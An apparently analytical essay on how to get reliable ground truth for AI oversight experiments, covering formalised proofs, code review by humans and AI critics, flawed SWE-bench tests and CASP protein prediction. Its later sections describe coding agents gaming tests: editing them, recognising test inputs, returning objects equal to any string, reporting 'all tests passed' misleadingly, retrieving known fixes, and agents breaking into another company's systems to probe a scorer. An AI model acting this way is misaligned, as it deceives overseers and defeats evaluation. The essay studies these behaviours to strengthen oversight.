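The scoring has some weaknesses. For the correct-or-flawed task, the main charts use F1, which gives no credit for correctly rejecting a flawed solution. If half of the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts all of them gets 0.67. Another model decides whether the error a judge describes matches the experts' description, so the ground truth depends partly on that model. Recchia and colleagues also chose errors serious enough to make the final answer wrong, so a judge can often catch one by solving the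 problem and comparing answers, without reading the argument. That method doesn't work for a research proof, because the conclusion may be true even if the proof is flawed.

### An experiment on individual steps

Formalisation could supply this kind of error label for research proofs if experimenters applied it to individual steps. Such an experiment might go as follows:

1. An AI writes a proof as a list of short numbered steps, each with its own precise claim.
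2. Specialists confirm a Lean statement of every claim before anyone judges the proof.
3. Judges read only the written version. They mark each step right or wrong within a fixed time, either alone or with help from a critic or a debate.
4. A separate AI prover tries to prove each claim in Lean from the earlier ones, and also tries to disprove it.
5. The experimenters score the judges on the steps that the prover has settled.

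This makes it harder for the prover to repair a flawed proof unnoticed. In the school-level example from Bastounis and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra replaced a wrong factorisation with a correct one and proved the theorem. If the wrong factorisation had been a numbered step, a prover could not have proved it but could have disproved it by setting x = 0. A disproof also gives the experimenters a certificate that a particular step is wrong, whereas a failed attempt to formalise a whole proof leaves them unsure whether the proof is wrong. The Logos tool's counterexample to a claim in Buzzard's document shows that such disproofs can arise in practice.

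A false step also makes the check unreliable for any later step that assumes it, so the experimenters would have to ignore those later steps or score judges only on whether they found the first error.

The design can still miss a bad justification for a true claim, because the prover may prove the claim another way. Shorter steps make this less likely, but they give the specialists more Lean statements to confirm. The experimenters could assume theorems cited from the literature, as Aleph Prover did, which would save months of work on some papers. Experts would then need to check that the AI had quoted each theorem correctly and that the Lean version matched it.

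The experiment also needs many wrong proofs. Aletheia's 137 flawed solutions would be a good start, because the AI was trying to get them right. If judges accepted 20% of them, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way, so the experiment could detect a large benefit from debate but not a small one.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI released a much larger supply in October 2026, consisting of 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that they came from about 4,000 attempted problems and form 372 families of related results, and that about half were unverified at release. Only some have Lean proofs. The others may contain errors. Over the coming months, people or theorem provers may establish whether many of them are correct, so judges could record their verdicts now.

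The experiment needs more than the manuscripts that already have Lean proofs. Those theorems are all true, provided that the formal statements express them correctly, and an experiment with only true theorems can measure false rejection but not false acceptance.

Waiting for more verdicts introduces a subtler bias, because provers will settle the manuscripts in some areas sooner than in others. Suppose that an experiment uses 400 manuscripts. Half are in areas that Mathlib covers well, and provers settle all of these, whether right or wrong. They settle none of the other half:

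| | Wrong manuscripts | Wrong manuscripts the judges accept | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas Mathlib covers well | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Other areas | 60 | 40 | 67% |
| All manuscripts | 80 | 45 | 56% |

The experimenters would see only the top row and report a rate of 25%, less than half the true figure. The numbers are invented, but an underestimate is plausible because areas with good Lean libraries tend to have standard definitions and well-understood methods, which help human readers as well as provers.

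To avoid this bias, experimenters could draw a random sample of manuscripts before anyone knows which ones provers will settle, and pay specialists to resolve any in the sample that provers do not. They would also have to keep news about the manuscripts from the judges, by choosing people who have not followed the release and AI models that were trained before it and have no internet access.

Even a random sample of the 722 would not represent the model's ordinary work, because OpenAI released manuscripts for only a fraction of the 4,000 problems, presumably the ones it considered most likely to be right or most interesting. Failed drafts on the other problems would probably supply many more wrong proofs, including some that looked right until somebody checked them, but OpenAI would have to release them.

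## Programs judged by people who cannot see the tests

Programming contests can supply thousands of wrong answers that a computer can label in seconds, which oversight experiments in mathematics often lack. Each problem comes with test inputs and the correct outputs, and experimenters can run these tests after people have spent a few minutes judging an AI's program.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used this design to study what happens to judges when training rewards a model for winning approval. The models it studied are now very old, but researchers still often cite the result.

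### Training for approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate only a sample of a model's answers, because rating every answer would cost too much. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings, then scores the remaining answers. If people tend to overlook a certain kind of mistake, the reward model will probably learn not to penalize it, and the model in training can then get higher scores without giving more correct answers.

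Wen and colleagues tested this on APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. They started with a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder that they had trained to imitate APPS's own solutions.

The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they built a substitute, and no person judged programs during training. In a pilot study, people had judged programs mostly by running simple tests of their own, 2.4 per program on average. The researchers therefore rewarded a program for passing the two easiest APPS tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. Passing the full set of tests, the measure of actual correctness, had a correlation of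 only 0.49 with people's verdicts.

### Ten students with ten minutes each

The judges were ten students with Python experience, mostly in computer science or electronic engineering. The researchers hired 20 and, after a practice round, dropped those who had been careless or appeared to have used ChatGPT. Judges had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. They could not see the APPS tests, copy the code into a chatbot, or tell whether the program was written before or after training.

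Judges also stated their confidence, which affected their pay:

| Stated confidence | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

A judge who was guessing would earn an average of $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by answering "unsure". The scheme gave judges a good reason to get the verdict right, but it deliberately discouraged "unsure", and Wen and colleagues warn against reading the stated confidence as a probability.

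After training, the judges approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs, but the share of correct programs barely changed. The judges' errors rose sharply:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| False-acceptance rate | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Random guessing would give 50% wrong verdicts. Nine of the ten judges made more errors after the model was trained. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort. The direction of the change is more certain than its size, because there were only ten judges and the false-acceptance rates come from only about 100 problems on which both versions of the model were wrong.

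In a control run, the researchers rewarded the model for passing all the APPS tests. It then solved more problems, and false acceptance rose much less. This suggests that the narrow reward, rather than training itself, made the programs misleading.

### How wrong programs looked right

A judge who runs three tests will miss many bugs even if nobody has trained the program to hide them. If a bug affects one input in ten, three random tests all miss it with probability 0.9³, or 73%. With 34 random tests, the probability falls to 0.9³⁴, or about 3%.

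Training made wrong programs harder to detect because they came to work on only the inputs that people try. One wrong program passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests, but it passed all four of a judge's tests, and the judge was certain it was correct. If the judge's tests had been a random sample of the APPS tests, the chance of passing all four would have been about 1 in 200 (0.268⁴).

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled loops and conditions. For one problem, the starting model's program passed 58.1% of the APPS tests, but it was clear enough that judges noticed a missing condition just by reading it. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%, but the judges could not follow it. They wrote three tests instead, and the program passed all three.

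Judges often began by looking for common mistakes, and the trained model made fewer of these. In one problem, the program must work out whether a cinema clerk can give change to everyone in a queue. The program written by the model before training looked up the banknotes of the two previous customers even for the first person in the queue, who has nobody ahead of them, and the judges spotted this easily. The trained model's program avoided this mistake and passed five of the judges' tests, but it was still wrong.

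The model misled the judges without being told to, and it didn't need any concept of a judge to do so. Rewarding it for passing two easy tests favoured programs that handle easy inputs, and the judges also tried easy inputs. This is somewhat circular because the researchers had designed the reward to resemble the judges' tests. But a reward model trained on people's ratings may copy their habits in a similar way.

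### A dispute over the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that bugs in the training setup may explain much of the result. Their criticism most weakens the other half of the study, in which models answered questions about long stories. The training code cut the stories so short that about 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model did not receive the stories. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and may have learned to sound correct instead. When Chandna and colleagues restored the full stories, switched to a newer model and changed the prompts, training raised accuracy substantially. They did not repeat the evaluation by human judges.

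The programming half had milder faults. The code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (word fragments). A tight limit might encourage dense code, and a model that sees only part of a problem might add odd conditions to cover the rest. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect there.

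Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed rewards were part of the design, that such cuts are common in training software, and that they never rewarded deceiving people. This is a fair answer to the charge that they built in the deception, but it doesn't support the claim that standard training produces it. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a model rewarded for passing a few easy tests can win more approval without writing more correct programs. The loss of readability is the least secure result, because the length limit could also explain it.

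### Bugs inserted on purpose

Hidden tests can't show whether a judge rejected a program for the right reason. Researchers can instead insert a known bug into a program and see whether a reviewer finds it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues did this at OpenAI to train and test CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that writes code reviews (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

Their method had four steps:

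1. A contractor added a subtle bug to a program written by ChatGPT and described it as if they had found it in a review.
2. The contractor checked that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor then compared several reviews of the altered program, without knowing who had written them, and rated whether each mentioned the bug.
4. These ratings trained a reward model, which in turn trained CriticGPT.

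Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more inserted bugs than the contractors who reviewed the same code. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience, spent a median of 50 minutes on each review and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' poor results mainly to short reviews, followed by unfamiliarity with particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

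The critics also reported problems that did not exist. In one example, a function was supposed to open files only inside the folder /safedir, and it checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a folder called /safedir-old would also pass the check. It then criticized the function for being read-only and warned of vulnerabilities, although the task had not asked for writing. Reviews that made more claims were more likely to include both a real bug and a false one. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's reviews produced more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and included fewer false bugs than CriticGPT did by itself.

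However, the bugs people insert differ from the mistakes a model makes on its own. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find, and CriticGPT learned to ignore kinds of error that were rare among them. Raters preferred the models' reviews to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but preferred CriticGPT's only 63% of the time on mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own and people had already caught. Wen and colleagues found a similar problem with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used such a probe to detect deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from the approval experiment.

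An appendix to the McAleese paper describes a trial much closer to an oversight experiment. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard contest problem, one that passed the hidden tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Reviews from an early critic did not significantly help them. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution, but the critic got only one attempt at each review and usually missed the bug. The results on inserted bugs alone would have made critics look clearly successful.

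### Code review since 2024

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI later built for everyday use. CriticGPT worked from short snippets only, but this reviewer can search a whole codebase and run programs. Both abilities helped it find more serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms.

The reviewer deliberately keeps quiet about some possible bugs. Its developers want a comment only if the following is positive:

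P(correct) × time saved − time to check − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes and a false alarm loses trust worth another 20 minutes. A comment with a 50% chance of being right is worth 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 minutes. At 30%, it is worth 18 − 10 − 14 = −6 minutes, so the reviewer should say nothing. Silence makes sense for a busy programmer, but a judge who treats it as approval would accept a program that the reviewer thought had a 30% chance of containing a serious bug. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk.

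OpenAI reports that programmers changed their code after 53% of its AI reviewer's comments on human-written changes and 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex. Programmers may follow a comment that is wrong, so these figures don't measure how often the reviewer was right. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that programmers adopted only 16.6% of the code suggested by AI reviewers, a significantly smaller share than for code suggested by people. Programmers can fix a problem without using the suggested code, so the two measures are not equivalent, but the contrast is a reason not to generalise from OpenAI's reviewer.

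The reviewer also found more of the known bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less time for reasoning. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports a related bias in which models tend to overrate code written by models and underrate code written by people. If a model's reviews are weakest on code like its own, tests on human-written bugs will overstate its ability as an overseer.

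The catch rate also depends on which bugs the experimenter inserts. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude caught all five textbook errors, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. Detection ranged from 0% to 100% for bugs that break an industry convention, such as dividing an annual insurance premium by 365 regardless of the year's length. Such code looks correct to a reviewer who doesn't know the convention. With so few bugs, an experimenter could get almost any catch rate by choosing different ones.

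Researchers also can't measure how often a reviewer rejects correct code if every program in the set contains bugs. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) instead has models judge programs known to be correct.

Judging code is still hard, even with newer models. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) tested models on judging code without running it. All of them did much worse than on earlier tests of this kind, although reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved when allowed to reason for longer. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) gave plausible but wrong code changes to Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models. At one setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong changes, but 16 of those reviews described the defect, so a judge who saw only the verdicts would have missed useful evidence. The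 model may have treated the behaviour in question as something the task did not require, in which case the hidden tests were stricter than the instructions.

The 2024 finding that models can catch bugs experienced programmers miss still looks sound, and so does the warning that they also report problems that don't exist. The finding that critics failed on contest code is less likely to hold. Debate helped some of the weaker judges in the 2026 experiment by Elasky and colleagues, which included contest problems, but those judges were models, not people. Nobody seems to have repeated the human half of the approval experiment with a reasoning model, so we don't know how far training for approval would mislead judges today.

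### Can a time limit stand in for a capability gap?

A student who could check a program properly in an hour may not be able to in ten minutes, so a time limit imitates a capability gap without creating one. In the Wen experiment, the human evaluators may even have been more capable than the model. Chandna and colleagues measured the starting model's success rate on APPS at 35%, and experienced programmers with unlimited time might well have beaten that.

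The usual reply is that a judge who lacks time and a judge who lacks skill both can't check everything. Each has to choose what to examine and trust the rest, and a model can learn to put its mistakes where the judge doesn't look. This is convincing about what a model can learn to do. The students' habit of trying small inputs would have been just as easy to exploit if they had lacked skill instead of time.

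The comparison is weaker for helping the judge. A programmer who is short of time can confirm the /safedir bug within a minute of reading about it, because finding it was the slow part, but pointing out the insurance bug does little for a judge who doesn't know how insurers count days and can't look it up. Experiments with time limits will therefore tend to overstate how much a critic can help a judge who lacks the relevant knowledge. McAleese's contractors, who had 50 minutes and gaps in their knowledge of software libraries, were probably closer to that position than Wen's students.

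People judging a program also need time to read any help they are given. In a randomised trial reported in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), code reviews took longer when reviewers could see patches suggested by an AI, because they felt they had to check the patches too. Under a strict time limit, checking such patches would leave less time for the program itself.

A ten-minute limit is a fair model of the job for many real judges, who are also short of time. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on 24 interviews and a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, describes AI producing code faster than people can review it. Those who used AI to review code reported no less difficulty keeping up.

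Experimenters could also measure how much of a judge's error rate comes from lack of time by randomly giving judges ten minutes, an hour or four hours to check the same programs. Suppose the false acceptance rate falls from 48% at ten minutes to 20% at an hour and stays there at four hours. Lack of time would then explain 28 of the 48 percentage points, and the other 20 would come from bugs that these judges can't find without help. A critic that reduced the 20% would be better evidence for oversight of a more capable AI than one that only helped people work faster.

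## How far hidden tests can be trusted

Wen and colleagues scored their student judges against the APPS tests, so any mistake in those tests counted as a judge's mistake. Tests can pass a wrong program or fail a correct one. Researchers have looked for both kinds of error, mainly in SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which AI systems fix problems in real software projects.

### Wrong programs that pass

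If a program is wrong on a share p of its possible inputs, each random test misses the fault with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, chance of passing 50 random tests. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 tests, and rarer faults need proportionally more. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, by Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, gives the example of a fault that affects one input in 10,000, which 1,000 random tests would miss 90% of the time.

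The wrong programs that pass hidden tests are the subtle ones. Suppose an AI writes 40 wrong programs, of which 30 fail on 30% of inputs and ten fail on 1%. Fifty random tests will almost certainly catch all of the first 30, but about six of the other ten will pass, a false-acceptance rate of 15%. If a judge correctly rejected all 40, the experimenters would count six of those verdicts as mistakes, and those six would involve the faults that were hardest to find.

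The formula is only a rough guide because testers don't usually choose inputs at random. A good tester tries the empty list, the negative number and the largest allowed value, because programs often break there, and a few such tests may be worth thousands of random ones. But testers can only test for faults they have thought of. For nearly a decade, the binary search in Java's standard library found the middle of a range by adding the two ends and halving the sum. In an array of more than about a billion elements, that sum can exceed the largest number an ordinary Java integer can hold, but nobody had tested the search on an array that long. Tests also tend to resemble each other, so 50 of them may be worth only ten independent ones.

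Amrollahi and colleagues list several efforts to measure false acceptance by writing more tests and rerunning the programs that passed. When researchers greatly expanded the tests for HumanEval, an early benchmark of short Python functions, about a third of the solutions that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. On SWE-bench, tests written by a language model exposed 92 wrong patches (proposed code changes) and showed that leaderboard scores were 6 to 7 points too high. Both efforts may undercount wrong programs, since the larger test suites can miss faults too.

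### Correct programs that fail

SWE-bench takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The AI gets the description of a reported problem and the code as it stood before a programmer fixed it, but it can't see the tests. Its patch is accepted if the tests for the original fix pass and the tests that passed before still do. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, three engineers to each, to remove unfair ones. OpenAI kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified.

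Many unfair tests survived too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500. These were the problems that o3, an older OpenAI model, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and they found serious faults in at least 59.4%:

| Fault | Problems | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
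| Tests require details of the original fix | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check behaviour that the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |

In one problem from the code-checking tool pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The programmer who wrote the original fix chose that name, and it isn't in the problem description, so a patch that does the same job under another name fails immediately. In another problem, from the algebra package SymPy, the original fix dealt with three issues, and the tests cover all of them even though the description covers only one.

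The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which o3 didn't solve reliably. Tests that reject correct patches make models fail, so they are more common among such problems than in the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Since o3 solved those reliably, their tests are probably not too strict. They could be too lenient, but an audit of failures wouldn't reveal that.

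Some models pass unfair tests because they have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. In an oversight experiment, a model that remembers the original patch would pass such tests, while one that works out an equally good alternative would fail. A model acting as the judge may also remember the patch, which would give it the ground truth that the experiment is meant to withhold.

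OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but retracted this advice in July 2026 after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers reviewed the same tasks, five to each, and counted 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. The main fault was usually a test that was too strict or a prompt that was incomplete or misleading. In other tasks, the main fault was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. These made up 4.1% of all tasks by the agents' count and 9.4% by the engineers'.

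If the audit is right, a model that passed every sound task in SWE-bench Pro and every task with thin tests would score about 77% by the agents' count and 75% by the engineers'. The best score had reached 80.3%, so on those figures the best model must have passed some tasks whose flawed tests or prompts should have made it fail. It may have guessed names from the project's conventions or remembered the original fix.

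OpenAI ran both audits, and it has an interest in finding fault with the tests because its models look worse when tests reject correct patches. But the second audit forced OpenAI to withdraw its own advice. Outside sources also provide some support. A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes an independent audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its coding index in mid-June.

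These tests are too strict because programmers wrote them to check one particular change, not every change that might solve the problem. Programming contests should be less affected because their organisers expect many different programs and test only the output. But a contest problem with several valid outputs still needs a checker that accepts all of them.

### Would the maintainers merge it?

A project's maintainers, who decide which changes enter it, can reject a patch that passes every test. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports on four maintainers' reviews of 296 AI patches from SWE-bench Verified. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.) The patches came from five models, and 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

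The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have refused about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' test scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than their scores from maintainers.

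Maintainers rejected some of the passing patches because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which are false acceptances by the tests. They rejected others for untidy code, which the tests were never meant to detect, so the rejections don't show that half of the passing patches were wrong. The models also had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as human programmers usually do, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. If maintainers turn down a third of the patches their own projects have already accepted, one maintainer's decision is too noisy to serve as ground truth for a single patch.

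The other 31 patches, which covered 27 issues, had failed the tests. The maintainers found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of these issues. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's audits may arise because 27 issues is a small sample and because OpenAI deliberately looked at the problems most likely to have unfair tests. Maintainers may also have refused some working patches because of their style, which would hide false rejections by the tests.

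### Tests compared with proofs

A formal proof that a program meets its specification covers every input, including those nobody thought to test. Amrollahi and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks should require such proofs. They tried this with Verina and VeriBench, two collections of small Lean programming tasks, each with a formal specification and tests.

Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.1 wrote a program for each task. If the program passed the tests, the same model got 50 attempts to prove that it met the specification. If all 50 failed, the model got 50 more to prove that the program violated the specification on some input.

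| | Opus 4.6, Verina | GPT-5.1, Verina | Opus 4.6, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 189 | 189 | 153 | 153 |
| Passed the tests | 142 | 136 | 60 | 44 |
| Proved correct | 29 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Undecided | 113 | 101 | 59 | 43 |

On Verina, Opus 4.6 passed the tests on 75% of the tasks but proved its program correct on only 15%. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that this gap does not measure how often tests pass wrong programs. Of the 382 programs that passed, the models proved 66 correct and none wrong, leaving 316 undecided. The tests may have passed no wrong programs, or the models may have failed to find the inputs that would expose them. Both models were weaker provers than the systems that settled Erdős problems later in 2026, so repeating the experiment with a stronger prover would probably leave fewer programs undecided.

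Six bugs in projects that SWE-bench draws on provide more direct evidence. In each case, a formal specification distinguishes the faulty code from the later fix, but the project's tests do not. Amrollahi and colleagues chose the six by hand, so the cases show that tests can miss such bugs but not how often they do.

Proofs would give an oversight experiment more reliable labels than tests would, if the specification were right. But the 66 proved programs, like OpenAI's manuscripts with Lean proofs, could only be used to measure how often overseers reject correct work.

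### Programs that fit the tests instead of the task

The formula for false acceptance also assumes that the program's author didn't tailor it to the tests. AI agents often do, just as AlphaEvolve exploited weak scoring programs in mathematics.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, ranging from a program that reads a data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, and a hidden test would do both in a single query. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did far worse on the hidden ones. Anthropic's Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had only memorised the test inputs.

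Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the intended job. Some of it is probably ordinary failure. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if they tried to make the features work together but couldn't.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, separated cheating from lack of skill by giving agents tasks that no honest program could pass. They used a model to alter the tests of existing problems in one of two ways:

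- A one-off change makes one test expect a wrong value. If the task implies that f(2) is 4, the test now requires 5.
- A conflicting change keeps the original test and adds a contradictory one, so f(2) must be both 4 and 5.

The final set of 349 SWE-bench problems excludes any whose altered tests the original fix or an empty patch could pass. Agents were instructed not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one. An agent that passed had therefore violated the specification.

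GPT-5 cheated to pass 76% of the SWE-bench problems with a one-off change. On SWE-bench problems with conflicting tests, it cheated to pass 54%, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. Agents cheated less on contest problems, where GPT-5 did so on 2.9% of those with a one-off change.

Some agents edited the tests despite being told not to. Others obeyed that instruction but wrote code that recognised the exact test input, or that counted how often a function had run and returned a different answer the second time. In one case, GPT-5 defined an object that compared as equal to any piece of text, so two contradictory tests both passed.

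How often models cheated depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. On contest problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under looser instructions and 1% under the strictest. On SWE-bench, giving it the option to stop and ask for human help cut its cheating rate from 54% to 9%, though this helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but agents then solved fewer of the ordinary problems.

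Zhong and colleagues also asked two Claude models to detect the cheating from transcripts of the agents' work. These judges caught 86–89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case, the task was to stop a program from relying on outdated option names, but an altered test required the old name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 passed the test and called the result "backward compatibility", and the judge accepted the excuse. Such transcripts would suit an oversight experiment because the solutions are certainly wrong and many come with a plausible defence.

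### Newer models

These rates are from 2025, and newer models vary even more. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four sound tests and one that contradicted the specification. Each model made 120 attempts in total:

| Model | Attempts with cheating | Cheating attempts that clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
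| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

Some of this may not be cheating. Agents were told to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, so an agent could reasonably decide that the odd test showed what the user really wanted. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to ImpossibleBench in *CheatBench*. When Ozer and Nti added a statement that the specification takes priority over the tests, agents did not cheat in any of 280 further attempts.

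In 97% of the cheating attempts, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning, but it explained the conflict clearly in only 30% of its reports. Unclear instructions therefore don't account for the poor reporting. Kimi K3 usually told the user what it had done. Gemini 3.6 Flash never clearly explained the conflict and often wrote that all tests had passed, which was true but misleading. A judge who relied on these reports would be unlikely to spot the problem.

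CheatBench measures cheating without contradictory tests. In its software tasks, the project's saved history contains the correct patch, and an agent that looks for it there is cheating. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol never looked, while Muse Spark 1.3 and Kimi K3 did on about half of the tasks. Good behaviour on code may not carry over to other work, as GPT-6 Sol averaged 72% across the benchmark's ten categories, which include mathematics and board games.

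### Keeping the tests hidden

Hidden tests protect an experiment only if the AI can't find them or the original solution. In *ProgramBench* (2026), models must rebuild existing programs from scratch. When the models had internet access, a panel of nine AI judges flagged the three stronger models for cheating on 20–36% of tasks, mostly by looking up the source code. The judges disagreed on 40–57% of tasks, so the true rate is uncertain. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91% on a multilingual version of SWE-bench in the standard set-up and 82% in a stricter one. Cursor attributes such gaps to models finding known fixes. In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, and METR concluded in August that they had mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked.

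Hidden tests also do little to distinguish cheating from honest error. *EvilGenie* (Gabor et al., 2025) let agents cheat on contest problems and compared ways of catching them. An AI judge did very well in clear-cut cases, and hidden tests added very little. A program that fails hidden tests may have the answers to the visible ones hard-coded, or it may just have a bug. The distinction doesn't matter in an experiment that measures only whether the program works.

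Experimenters who use contest problems can create the tests after the AI has submitted its program, so the AI can't find them beforehand. If they have a solution they trust, a computer can run it and the AI's program on new random inputs and compare the outputs. Three hundred inputs would usually catch a fault that affects 1% of cases, and running thousands more would take very little computing time. This is much harder with SWE-bench, where the only trusted solution is one programmer's patch and a patch that behaves differently may be just as good.

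## Protein structures predicted by AI and scored against experiment

Checking a predicted protein structure, unlike running more tests on a program, takes a laboratory experiment, which can last months.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long, made from 20 kinds of amino acid. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. A structure predictor takes the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, and outputs the position of every atom. A chain of 300 amino acids has more than 2,000 atoms, not counting hydrogen.

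Nobody can work out the shape by reading the sequence, because amino acids at opposite ends of the chain may touch, and the position of each depends on the others. Even if each of the 300 amino acids could take only three positions relative to its neighbour, the chain would have 3³⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³, possible shapes.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, relies heavily on evidence from evolution. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 20 touches a negatively charged one at position 85. If a mutation makes the first negative, the two repel each other and the protein may stop working, unless another mutation makes the second positive. Surviving species therefore tend to have both changes or neither. When two positions change together across thousands of related sequences, they are probably close together in the folded protein. AlphaFold's neural network learned to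 predict atomic positions from these patterns by training on the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures.

### How CASP keeps the answers unknown

CASP has run every two years since 1994. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17* (2026) describes the procedure for the latest round:

1. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they expect to make public soon.
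2. The organisers release the sequences, but not the structures.
3. Research groups submit their predictions before a deadline.
4. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structures as these become available.

Assessors cannot compete in the part of CASP they assess, and participants may not contact them directly. The main protection is that the structures are not yet public, so a model cannot have memorised them in training, whereas some models had memorised fixes in SWE-bench. A model's training data may still include a closely related protein. The CASP17 organisers therefore looked for immune-complex and RNA targets without known relatives.

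### Measuring how close a prediction is

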